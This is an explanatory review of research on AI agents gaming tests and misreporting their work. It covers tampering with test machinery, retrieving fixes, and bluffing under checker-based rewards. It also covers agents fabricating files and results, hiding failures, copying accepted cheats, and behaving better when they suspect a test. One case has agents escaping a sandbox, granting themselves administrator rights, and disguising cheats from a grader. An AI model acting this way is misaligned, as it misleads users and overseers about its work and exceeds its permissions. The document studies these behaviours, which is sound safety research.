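When an agent looks up the answer, its log shows where the answer came from. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team reviewed how one of its models behaved on training tasks. Overall, 60% of runs passed. The model retrieved a ready-made solution in 4.3% of runs, and 72.3% of those passed. It tampered with the test machinery in 8.3% of runs, and 41.5% of those passed. The pass rate for runs with tampering may be low because the team had already closed some known loopholes, but agents may also tamper more often on tasks they are failing.

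The team then trained the model with tests as the only reward. On three versions of SWE-bench, 40.2% of runs passed without a known shortcut and another 28.6% passed after using one, so about 42% of all passes used a shortcut. Unlike the short Python tasks, these tasks contained shortcuts the model could find. Late in training, the pass rate could stay high while passes without a shortcut fell sharply.

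Some models search for an existing fix even when none is available. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gave eight models 20 difficult tasks from large projects such as Linux, with three runs per task. The environment had no internet access and no trace of the later fixes. On 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one model still searched for one, for example by checking the project's history for later changes or scanning the whole disk for a newer copy of the code.

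Gui defines cheating broadly enough to include listing installed libraries, which engineers do routinely, and accepts that checking installed packages was ordinary engineering on one task. Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui tested separately as a baseline, met the definition of cheating only on that task. Gui attributes the searching to earlier training in environments that leaked answers. This is plausible, but Gui trained no models and so couldn't test it.

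The same Claude model behaved differently when it could retrieve the answers. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that 63% of Opus 4.8 Max's successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro retrieved the fix instead of working it out. The tasks and tools differed from Gui's, but the result shows that good behaviour in a sealed environment doesn't guarantee the same in an open one.

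### A verdict that no test can confirm

All these studies counted bad passes, not false reports. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, made the report itself the thing that earns the reward. In their main example, a model has to say whether a Python function is correct. If it answers BUGGY, it must give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails, and a program can check this. No number of tests can prove that the function is correct. The reward works as follows:

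- CORRECT earns *b*, whether or not it is true.
- BUGGY with a valid counterexample earns *r*.
- BUGGY with an invalid counterexample earns nothing.

When a function is buggy, answering CORRECT is false but always earns a fixed reward. The honest alternative, trying to find a counterexample, succeeds with probability *p*, so it earns *pr* on average. This reverses the earlier example of an agent that had failed a task, where admitting the failure earned a fixed reward and the reward for a false claim was uncertain.

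As in DeepSeek-AI's method, training compares each answer with the average of its group, although Bottman and Oblomkov don't divide by the standard deviation. Suppose the model gives *n* answers about a buggy function, of which *k* are bluffs. The group's average reward is expected to be:

(*k* × *b* + (*n* − *k*) × *pr*) / *n*

Subtracting this from the average reward for each kind of answer gives the expected advantages:

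Bluff: (*n* − *k*)/*n* × (*b* − *pr*)

Attempt: *k*/*n* × (*pr* − *b*)

Whatever the mix of answers, training favours attempts only when *pr* is greater than *b*. Honesty should therefore survive if:

*pr*/*b* > 1

If *p* is 0.66 and *b* is 1, *r* must be greater than about 1.52. If *r* is only 1.3, an attempt earns 0.86 on average. In a group of four bluffs and four attempts, the bluffs then have an expected advantage of +0.07 and the attempts −0.07. Training would teach the model to bluff even though it can find a valid counterexample two times out of three.

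Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on bug-finding with two code models, and on logic puzzles with a general model of 3 billion parameters. Each puzzle lists facts and rules and asks whether a conclusion follows from them. To imitate the code task, they gave the model a reward of *b* for claiming that the conclusion follows, even without a proof. They gave it *r* for answering that the conclusion doesn't follow, but only if it also listed every conclusion that does.

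A seventh condition used school maths problems, where answering "I don't know" had a guaranteed payoff. The table includes only ratios at which every run had the same outcome, and gives the ones closest to the threshold. A run survived if the model was at least 60% honest at the end and collapsed if it was at most 20% honest.

| Task and model | *p* before training | *pr*/*b* at which every run collapsed | *pr*/*b* at which every run survived |
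|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step puzzles, 3B | 0.77 | 0.80 (2 runs) | 0.95 (4 runs) |
| Two-step puzzles, 3B after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 (1 run) | 1.10 (1 run) |
| Three-step puzzles, 3B | 0.66 | 0.80 (1 run) | 1.07 (2 runs) |
| Three-step puzzles, 3B after extra training | 0.77 | none | 1.07 (3 runs) |
| Bug-finding, Qwen 3B | 0.735 | 0.95 (1 run) | 2.00 (1 run) |
| Bug-finding, Phi 3.8B | 0.708 | 0.95 (1 run) | 2.00 (1 run) |
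| School maths, 1.5B | 0.701 | 0.78 (2 runs) | 0.94 (1 run) |

No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. Some runs with a ratio slightly below 1 did not collapse either, but the code models needed a ratio above 1 to do well before the experiment ended.

The maths runs used the kind of scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose. Even at the highest penalty for a wrong answer, the rule favoured answering any problem that the model had more than a 90% chance of getting right. But in both runs the model said "I don't know" to at least 99% of problems, including every problem it had solved in eight out of eight attempts before training.

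### A checker against a lottery

The simple rule treats *p* as fixed, but training with a checker that rewards only valid attempts also improves the model's attempts. A ratio that starts just below 1 can therefore rise above it. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race, because bluffs become more common in the meantime and the improvement helps only if the model is still making attempts when the ratio passes 1.

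To isolate the effect of checking, they compared the checker with a lottery. The lottery gave a reward of *r* at random, whether or not the attempt was valid, with a probability equal to the model's initial *p*. Both gave the same average reward at the start, but the lottery's average did not rise as the model improved.

The experiment on two-step puzzles had four runs with each reward, all starting at a ratio of 0.95. Honesty here is the share of puzzles without a valid proof on which the model says so. Honesty fell at first in all eight runs. With the checker, it recovered to between 68% and 85% after 160 steps, while with the lottery it ended at 1% or less. The success rate in the checked runs had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the ratio to about 1.07. In the last steps of training, the model's attempts were valid 12 percentage points more often than at the start, and only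 about 1 point of that came from attempting easier puzzles.

Nine matched pairs of runs started below the threshold. All nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the checked runs survived, two collapsed and two ended in between. But a checker can rescue a run only within a narrow range. At 0.93, only one of two checked runs survived. For the three-step puzzles at 0.92, Bottman and Oblomkov predicted in advance that each checked run had a 4% to 13% chance of surviving. None of the three survived, but they ended between 20% and 47% honest, while the three lottery runs ended at 0.2% or less.

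### The pull of correct programs

The simple rule also ignores functions that really are correct. On these, CORRECT is the right answer and earns *b*, while BUGGY earns nothing because no valid counterexample exists. Training on correct functions makes CORRECT more likely, and because the model uses the same weights for every function, it also makes CORRECT more likely on buggy ones. With this effect included, a training step makes the model more honest about buggy functions when:

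*p̃r*/*b* > 1 + κ

The success rate *p̃* gives more weight to functions on which the model still gives both verdicts. For the code task, κ is:

κ = *s* × W(correct) / W(buggy)

Each W measures how much the model's verdicts vary on one kind of function. If *h* is the probability that the model answers BUGGY, a function adds *h* × (1 − *h*) to W, which is 0.25 when the model gives each verdict half the time and 0 when it always gives the same one. The coupling, *s*, measures how much an update on a correct function changes the verdict on a buggy one, relative to the change from an update on another buggy function. The formula is approximate because it treats each update as small and uses an average coupling for all functions.

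For the Qwen code model, *s* was 0.89 and the ratio of the two W values was 1.04, so κ started at about 0.9. Since *p̃* was also lower than *p*, honesty should have risen from the start only if *pr*/*b* was above about 2.1. But as the model settles on the right verdict for correct functions, W(correct) shrinks and κ falls towards zero. If *pr*/*b* is between 1 and 2.1, honesty should therefore fall first and then recover.

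The dip was large on code, where the Qwen model's detection rate for buggy functions at a ratio of 1.25 fell from 66% to 0% by step 30, then climbed to 39% by step 100. A developer who stopped at step 30 would have kept a model that bluffed about every buggy function, though further training would have partly corrected it. In one run without any correct functions, the dip disappeared and detection reached 92% by step 10, but by step 30 this model was also calling every correct function buggy.

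The coupling also works in the other direction. If the reward for BUGGY is too high, training that makes BUGGY more likely on faulty functions also makes it more likely on correct ones. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that this effect would start to dominate at a ratio of about 2.2. The table shows each model's final verdicts from one run at each ratio. The runs lasted 100 steps, except Phi's run at 1.25, which lasted 200.

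| *pr*/*b* | Buggy functions called buggy: Qwen, Phi | Correct functions called correct: Qwen, Phi |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66%, 65% | 80%, 74% |
| 0.95 | 0%, 3% | 100%, 100% |
| 1.25 | 39%, 49% | 97%, 94% |
| 2 | 74%, 66% | 79%, 78% |
| 3 | 93%, 87% | 45%, 52% |

At a ratio of 3, the models called about half of the correct functions buggy, although doing so never earned them any reward. This ratio would have looked like the best one if honesty had been measured only on the buggy functions. The lower limit of 2.1 and the upper limit of 2.2 are also so close that almost no ratio allowed honesty to rise from the start without producing more false bug reports.

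### Generous pay first

Developers may not want to keep the ratio high. A model that has already improved and settled on the right verdict for correct cases should remain honest at a lower ratio. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest starting with a high ratio and reducing it once the model's current success rate is high enough to keep *pr*/*b* above 1.

They tested this in one run on the two-step puzzles, with 100 steps at a ratio of 3 followed by 100 steps at 0.95, both based on the original *p*. The model stayed 89% to 99% honest after the cut. In runs that used 0.95 from the start, honesty fell as low as 6% before recovering. The checker also mattered during the first 100 steps. With the lottery in its place for those steps, *p* didn't improve, and honesty fell to 29% after the cut before recovering to 83%.

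The difference was larger on the three-step puzzles. The researchers first rewarded only answers with valid proofs or lists, which raised *p* from 0.66 to 0.77. They then switched to a lower reward, at which the ratio was 0.92 for the original model and 1.07 for the improved model. In three runs, the improved model never fell below 67% honesty and ended at 78% to 82%. Three runs that began with the lower reward fell to between 4% and 15% honesty and ended at 20% to 47%. All three successful runs started from the same improved model, so they don't show how reliably the first phase produces a suitable one.

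### What small models on artificial tasks can show

Paired runs that differ only in the reward are strong evidence that the reward caused the difference in honesty. The puzzle experiments also suggest that the collapsed models could still distinguish puzzles with a valid proof from those without. Before training, the researchers fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. After the collapse, in 92% to 99% of pairs containing one puzzle of each kind, the probe still gave the puzzle with a proof the higher score. But the scores had shifted, and the original cutoff misclassified 55% to 98% of the puzzles without a proof, so classifying the puzzles reliably would have required a new cutoff.

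The exact thresholds are less likely to carry over to large agents. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters and trained for at most 200 steps, and each result on code comes from a single run. Each bug changed one place in a short function, and the reward excluded tests that would have exposed it, to simulate bugs that a real test suite misses. An agent on a long task can do much more than bluff or attempt a proof, and its chance of success varies from task to task.

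The threshold also depends on the training formula. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that dividing by the standard deviation, as DeepSeek-AI does, would lower the threshold for one of their puzzle models from a *pr*/*b* of about 1 to about 0.77, but they didn't train with that formula.

If a program can check both answers, developers can avoid the problem by rewarding only answers with valid evidence. In the puzzle runs with such a reward, honesty stayed at or above 90% throughout. Such a reward isn't possible for a claim like "the code has no bugs".

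### From gaming tests to other misconduct

Learning to game tests might also make a model less honest elsewhere, for instance by strengthening a general tendency to break rules. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in unrelated situations. Anthropic reported this effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Its researchers taught models ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in the prompt or through invented documents, and then trained them on tasks where cheating worked. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in tests unrelated to coding rewards.

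Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's models or training tasks, so Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four open models. Their paper, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found that cheating was easy to produce but wider misconduct appeared inconsistently. When the prompt described the hacks and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to use them under most settings. In the four runs with the most serious misconduct, the overall misalignment score was only 4.0% to 6.4%.

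When the models learned about the hacks from roughly 70,000 invented documents, only the two OLMo models learned to cheat. Their overall scores ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%, mostly because of a test in which a model can frame a colleague. In one run, the model did this 65% of the time. Compared with control runs, which had the same training but couldn't cheat, the increase was clear for the larger OLMo model but less certain for the smaller one, whose control run had also become somewhat worse. The documents alone raised the scores of two models before any reinforcement learning, whereas Anthropic had found no such effect.

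Some of the models' written reasoning was also misleading. The models appeared to work on a genuine solution and then cheated without mentioning it. This happened more often when training included a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested whether character training would prevent such problems. They trained the open model gpt-oss-20b on rules that included being honest and never gaming an evaluation, then rewarded cheating on coding tasks. They measured cheating with tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. Without character training, the model's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on one set of these tasks.

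The character-trained models also learned to cheat on code, although they cheated about half as often as the original model on short writing tasks. Cheating on code didn't decrease when about a quarter of the training included questions that rewarded following the rules. On one of the two coding benchmarks, monitors caught fewer of these models' cheats, apparently because the models cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to detect.

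Egregious misalignment stayed near zero in this study, and other harmful behaviour increased only slightly. One character-trained model lied more on the MASK benchmark after it learned to cheat. But lying also rose after training on bug-fixing tasks that the researchers hadn't made easy to cheat on, so cheating may not have been the cause.

A separate experiment rewarded answers to harmful requests disguised as maths problems. By the end, character-trained models gave such answers about as often as the original model. When they did, their reasoning included an argument that their rules didn't apply 92% of the time, for example because a homemade knife was "just a small weapon". The original model's reasoning included such an argument in 34% of cases.

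The choice of models may partly explain the disagreement with Anthropic. Khursheed and colleagues used a model that OpenAI had already given extensive safety training, and Golechha and colleagues also got weaker results from the larger model in that family. The results also depend on the tests. In the replication, even the worst runs scored below 5% on the general questions that Khursheed and colleagues used to measure egregious misalignment, and most of the increase came from the scenario about framing a colleague. Gaming tests can therefore lead to false statements about other people, but these results don't show that it generally does.

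### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

When a model is told not to cheat and cheats anyway, training rewards it for disobeying. Anthropic also tried telling the model during training that cheating on the tests was acceptable. It reported that the model still learned to cheat but no longer developed the wider misalignment. A likely explanation is that cheating was now permitted, so training no longer rewarded disobedience.

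Permission to cheat may affect a model's behaviour less when it comes from a document the model reads before training on the tasks than when it comes from an instruction attached to each task. Khursheed and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Jose and Stastny in which documents presented cheating as acceptable, but models that learned to cheat still became misaligned.

Prohibiting cheating can do harm when the reward still favours it. A 2026 study by Colognese and Ward gave models an anti-cheating character and then rewarded cheating. The models that learned to cheat anyway made more excuses in their reasoning and more often failed to mention the cheating there. Permitting cheating might avoid some of that concealment, but the model still earns nothing extra for admitting to the shortcut in its report.

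## Staged tests of agents that can hide a failure

Researchers can also test how a finished model reports failure, without training it further. They give it a task it can't complete as specified because a tool is broken, data is missing or the requirements contradict each other. They don't mention the problem, but the model usually runs into it while working. They then compare the model's final message with the log of what happened.

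### Broken tools and missing files

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks of this kind, covering five task types and eight scenarios from fields such as medicine, economics and law. The title refers to research on employees who hide bad news from their superiors. The instructions never encouraged the agents to lie, and the researchers removed any wording that pressured the agents to succeed or warned them against making things up.

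They counted a report as deceptive if it made the task look more successful than it had been, whatever the reason, so some of the reports counted as deceptive may have been honest mistakes. GPT-5 judged the reports. An agent that openly guessed or named a different source counted as honest.

| What went wrong | What counted as a misreport | Average rate | Lowest and highest rates |
|---|---|---|---|
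| The tool for reading the file is broken | Answering without mentioning this or naming another source | 63% | 28% (GPT-4.1), 98% (Kimi-K2) |
| The file doesn't contain the answer | Giving a definite answer anyway | 76% | 55% (Llama 3.1), 90% (Kimi-K2) |
| The file won't open, but one with a similar name will | Answering from the other file without saying so | 54% | 3% (Llama 3.1), 90% (GLM-4.5) |
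| The agent has no tool for downloading a file | Not mentioning that the download failed | 72% | 30% (Gemini 2.5 Pro), 98% (Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus) |
| The file to download doesn't exist | Not mentioning that the download failed | 58% | 0% (GPT-5), 83% (DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus) |

The last average comes from the 11 individual rates, because the paper's printed average of 61% doesn't match them.

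Some agents that failed to download a file also invented one, saved it under the requested name, and analysed it as if it were real. This happened in 22% of tasks without a download tool and about 45% of tasks where the file did not exist. GPT-5 often wrote such files too, but almost always labelled them as synthetic, so they rarely counted against it.

The logs rule out an honest mistake in at least some cases. One agent searched for the dose of a blood thinner, and its code printed "Dose found: None", but it then reported a specific dose with a plausible explanation. Guo and colleagues selected the ten logs they describe in detail, so those ten don't show how many of the other misreports contradicted something the agent had just read.

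A single score would not summarise a model's honesty across these tasks. Llama 3.1 almost never substituted another file without saying so, but it also almost never mentioned that the download tool was missing. GPT-5 always reported that a nonexistent file couldn't be downloaded, but it hid 73% of the failures caused by the missing tool.

The wording of the task made a large difference. Guo and colleagues varied it for three of the models with high rates of misreporting:

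| Change to the instructions | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Kimi-K2 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No required answer format | 88% → 48% | 95% → 73% | 88% → 53% |
| No second task after the download | 90% → 70% | 90% → 76% | 63% → 60% |
| An explicit request not to guess and to report problems | 64% → 25% | 83% → 50% | 78% → 30% |

Many of the tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. An agent that follows the format strictly may have nowhere to say that the file wouldn't open. Some of these misreports may come from obeying the user too literally, and developers could prevent them by adding a field for reporting problems. Removing the second task made agents somewhat more likely to mention a failed download, but no less likely to invent the file.

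Guo and colleagues describe the effect of the explicit request as limited. It cut the rate by more than half for two of the three models, but even the best of them left a quarter of the failures unreported.

They suggest that training may favour answers that look helpful and complete, and that an error message in the middle of a long log may be too weak a signal to make the agent stop. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment can't test either because it compares finished models whose training differs in many ways. It also can't test their suggestion that GPT-5 did well on nonexistent files because OpenAI had trained it to be less deceptive. Testing that would require a version of GPT-5 without that training.

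### Summaries of failed coding work

These models all date from 2025 or earlier. Tests of newer models appear in system cards, where developers describe how they evaluated a model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, includes a test of whether a model summarises coding work honestly.

The model receives the log of an unfinished coding session as if the work were its own. The log shows clear signs of failure, such as failing tests, missing features or design decisions that nobody approved. The user then asks for a status report or a description of the code change, sometimes after praising the work. A summary counts as dishonest if it doesn't mention the failures.

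Anthropic says that earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time, and that Mythos 5 did so slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.8 but much less often than the rest. Anthropic presents the exact rates in a chart, and Digital Applied (2026) reports them as 4.6% for Fable 5, 3.7% for Opus 4.8 and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6, which fits Anthropic's description.

Sonnet 4.6's 65.2% comes from unusually tempting cases, so it isn't an estimate of how often the model misreports its work in general. Anthropic took the cases from logs of earlier training runs, choosing ones where the model in training had misled the user. The logs are shorter than those of similar failures in real use, and the model being tested didn't do the work it describes. Anthropic expects the ranking of models to hold in real use, but it also calls its tests of diligence "toy" evaluations that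 are less predictive of long sessions, where it considers such failures most likely.

In a related test, models had to extend a script that counted missing ages as zero. Opus 4.8 corrected the calculation and explained the change. Mythos 5 left the zeros in and called them a "convention", although it told the user that they lowered the results. Both disclosed the flaw, so a grader that checked only for disclosure would give them the same score. But Mythos 5's framing might still lead a reader to conclude that someone had chosen to count the ages that way.

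Mythos 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 when a prompt relied on something that wasn't there. Anthropic wrote 500 prompts that asked for an action, such as running code or reading a file, but gave the model no tool for it. Mythos 5 invented a result in 13% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.8. When the prompt mentioned an attachment or earlier conversation that didn't exist, the rates were 18% and 9%. Anthropic links the higher rates to a greater willingness to attempt an answer, which also helped Mythos 5 answer more factual questions correctly. On MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure, Mythos 5 lied more often than Opus 4.8 but less often than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

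Another test measured whether models report seeing information they shouldn't have. The models had to solve problems using Anthropic's internal systems, where loose access permissions could expose the answers. When the instructions described using leaked answers as "cheating", this made every Claude model less likely to mention in its final explanation that it had used them. Even when the instructions explicitly asked models to report leaks, Mythos 5 failed to do so in about a quarter of the runs where it saw one.

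In the great majority of cases, though, the models admitted it when asked directly in a follow-up message. This is more useful to auditors than to ordinary users, who have no reason to ask about a leak they don't suspect.

Anthropic also gave models tasks to complete through a computer's graphical interface, after making the intended solution impossible. In one example, the user asks the model to forward an email that doesn't exist. The model should report the problem, but it may instead write the email itself and send it. Mythos 5 found such workarounds slightly more often than Opus 4.8, whether the instructions encouraged or discouraged them, though discouraging them did reduce the rate.

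### Coding problems with a wrong test

Coding problems allow a stricter version of this test. ImpossibleBench (Zhong et al., 2025) changes existing coding benchmarks so that the tests contradict the task description. Suppose the description requires a function to return 4 for a certain input, but the test requires 5. Correct code fails, and a model can pass only by violating the description, for example with a line that returns 5 for that one input, so a high pass rate is a sign of cheating rather than ability.

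In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) instructed agents not to modify or bypass the tests and not to write code for specific test inputs. If the task was impossible, they were to write "ABORT" and explain why. An agent could therefore be honest either by reporting a faulty test or by submitting correct code that failed it.

OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. Vaid then used the same problems to study what happens when agents can see how a grader treated someone else's cheating.

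### What agents learn from a grader's mistakes

Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, fixing the design and main analysis before each one began. Vaid counted each session that submitted work as one agent, for a total of 20,111. The agents ran on six commercial models, but 80% used gpt-5.6-luna.

In most of the experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. Each entry had an automatic label, "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Because one test was wrong, the grader accepted cheats and rejected correct code.

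In the first experiment with teams, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These agents saw whatever their teammates had happened to submit, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways, such as which problems they were working on. Vaid therefore went on to write the records in advance and change one feature at a time. The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna:

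| What changed | Cheating without the change | Cheating with the change |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions say that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 6% | 44% |
| The record contains one accepted cheat | 44% | 96% |
| A line below the accepted cheat says that an audit reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| A note above the accepted cheat admits that the test is faulty | 95% | 81% |

The jump from 7% to 94% therefore has two parts. Telling agents how acceptance worked produced much of the cheating, before any teammate had cheated. (Working in a team may also have made some difference, because the first row compares agents working alone that read this sentence with team members that didn't read it and whose record was empty.) Seeing an accepted cheat then roughly doubled the rate.

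Agents may copy an accepted cheat because they take its acceptance as permission or because it shows them how to pass the test, and the evidence supports both explanations. Agents copied the same code far more often when the record labelled it as accepted than when it was rejected, unlabelled or later reversed, and they often cited the acceptance as a justification in their written reasoning. But when Vaid removed only the labels, 74 of 84 agents still copied the cheat, compared with 81 of 84 when the labels were present. Catching a cheat only partly prevented later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

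A grader's mistake can therefore do more damage when other agents can see it. Besides giving one piece of work a score it didn't deserve, a visible false pass shows other agents how to get the same score and suggests that the method is allowed. This happened without any change to the models' weights. If developers trained on such runs, they would also reward every copied cheat that passed.

Seeing a test reject correct code can also lead agents to cheat. In one experiment, six honest teammates had submitted correct code that failed the faulty test. When the record included their code, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. The audit of SWE-Gym found that tests that reject correct repairs are common in real training tasks.

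Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating if they warned the others early enough. After a teammate pointed out the faulty test in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't label the cheat, and 82% did when the record already showed it as accepted. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests and making sure warnings reach the team before code is accepted. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might also help, but Vaid didn't test this.

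Seeing a cheat accepted had a larger effect on later work when the agent kept its memory of the earlier task. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. On one problem, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents posted no warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid doesn't explain the difference, so the 30% isn't a general estimate of how far a cheat will spread.

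The models also differed sharply in how often they cheated. Seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, but gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to only 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it saw an accepted cheat it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs. Its training may explain this, but Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and couldn't compare versions trained differently. The ranking may depend on the task. Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied its teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

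These experiments judged cheating by the code alone. Each agent could attach a note to its submission, but an agent that openly described its workaround there still counted as a cheater. The results therefore show how often agents chose to make impossible work look successful, but not how often they also described it falsely.

### Models that recognise the test

An impossible task can look artificial, and a model that notices may behave better than it would in real use. OpenAI acknowledges that such awareness has affected the results of some alignment tests.

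Anthropic tries to measure evaluation awareness by examining a model's internal activity during simulated conversations. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic found signs in 43% of these conversations that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a specific choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the other results in the system card.

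In a small experiment from November 2026, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong author peralice (2026) tested models in a coding environment with a deliberately tempting shortcut. Adding one sentence to the prompt, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same sentence made little difference for Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%.

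This result comes from a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative. The added sentence is also much more obvious than the clues in a typical test. But the result shows that a low rate of cheating can depend on what the model believes about its situation. If a model suspects a test without being told, researchers may measure a rate closer to 7% than to 34%.

Across a benchmark of such environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, against about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But Fable 5.2 did exploit an accidental flaw in the grader for a task from an ordinary coding benchmark. From these and other runs, peralice concluded that Fable 5.2 misreports its work and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does, and that the improvement was mostly limited to recognisable traps.

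The misreports were also easy to miss. When peralice first skimmed the runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions were convincing enough that the grader seemed wrong. A closer look at the code showed that the numbers in the descriptions differed slightly from the ones the model had used, and that the difference changed what the solutions did.

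## What laboratories have recorded in their own training and use

Staged tests don't show how often models misreport their work in ordinary training and use. Laboratories have records of both and have published some of what they found, sometimes because something had gone wrong.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. It tried too hard to please users by flattering them, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

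OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy of a model update partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company trains its models on several reward signals, which cover such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the shift toward sycophancy larger.

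OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and it called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't publish a comparison with a model trained without the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. The case concerns agreement rather than false reports of work. But Williams and colleagues had found that training on simulated users' ratings could produce both, and the update shows that a large laboratory's checks can miss a related problem.

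Those checks included an A/B test, in which a small group of users tried the new version and liked it. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the test missed the same problem as the reward. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and released the model because the users liked it. It later called this the wrong decision. It has since committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception even when the A/B results look good.

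### Tasks that no model had solved

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's investigation covers the break-in, how the agents dealt with impossible tasks, and what they believed about their grader.

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known vulnerability and must write an attack that exploits it. As proof, the agent must retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. The agents were supposed to work separately and had set up the board without permission. They rarely gave up on a task, and they were more likely to use the board when the task was harder or when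 they had more room to reason.

Some of the unsolved tasks probably have no solution. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, cites an estimate from ExploitGym's creators that the intended attack is impossible for about 30% to 40% of the programs. That is more than the 22% of tasks that no model had solved. One possible reason is that OpenAI's version of the grader checked only the flag, so an agent could have passed an impossible task by getting the flag another way.

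### Shortcuts that earned reward

ExploitGym was a test and didn't train the agents, so the incident alone can't show what their training had rewarded. OpenAI therefore reviewed millions of earlier runs from training and testing, using automatic monitors that read the models' written reasoning, actions and final answers.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing its code. It could send inputs to the hidden original and compare the outputs with its own. The agent found a way to access the hidden library itself, copied it exactly and received a positive reward. In its reasoning, it wondered whether this undermined the grading, then decided that it just needed to solve the task.

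In another task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and set the post's "updated" time to a particular value. The site had no function for this, so the agent gave itself administrator rights and changed the time. It received a positive reward for this too. An honest report that the site didn't allow the change would have left the task unfinished.

OpenAI hadn't meant to create tasks like this one. It tries to repair faulty tasks, but it says unstable infrastructure and the scale of its training make it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. In training runs that contributed to the main model behind the incident, cheating and searching the environment for tools and files outside the task both became more common over time. Most of the cheating was simple, such as finding the answer on a public website or in a project's version history. OpenAI adds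 that developers sometimes want an agent to find a shortcut, which makes it hard to decide what to penalise.

These records connect behaviour to reward more directly than a staged test can, because they contain the shortcut, the reward it earned and what the model did later in training. But they don't prove that the rewards caused the increase. The model was also becoming more capable, and a more capable model may find more shortcuts whatever the reward. Separating the two effects would require a matching training run in which shortcuts earned no reward, and OpenAI doesn't describe one.

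### Altering the record for an automatic grader

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any of their tasks. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded from it that a model would also check the transcript of each run and fail any agent that hadn't obtained its flag through the intended vulnerability. Many therefore looked for ways to make a cheat resemble a real solution.

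OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's grader never made this check. Some agents kept working for days after they had found the correct flag, which had no effect on their scores. An agent can therefore try to hide how it got a result because of what it believes about the grader, even when the grader wouldn't have penalised it.

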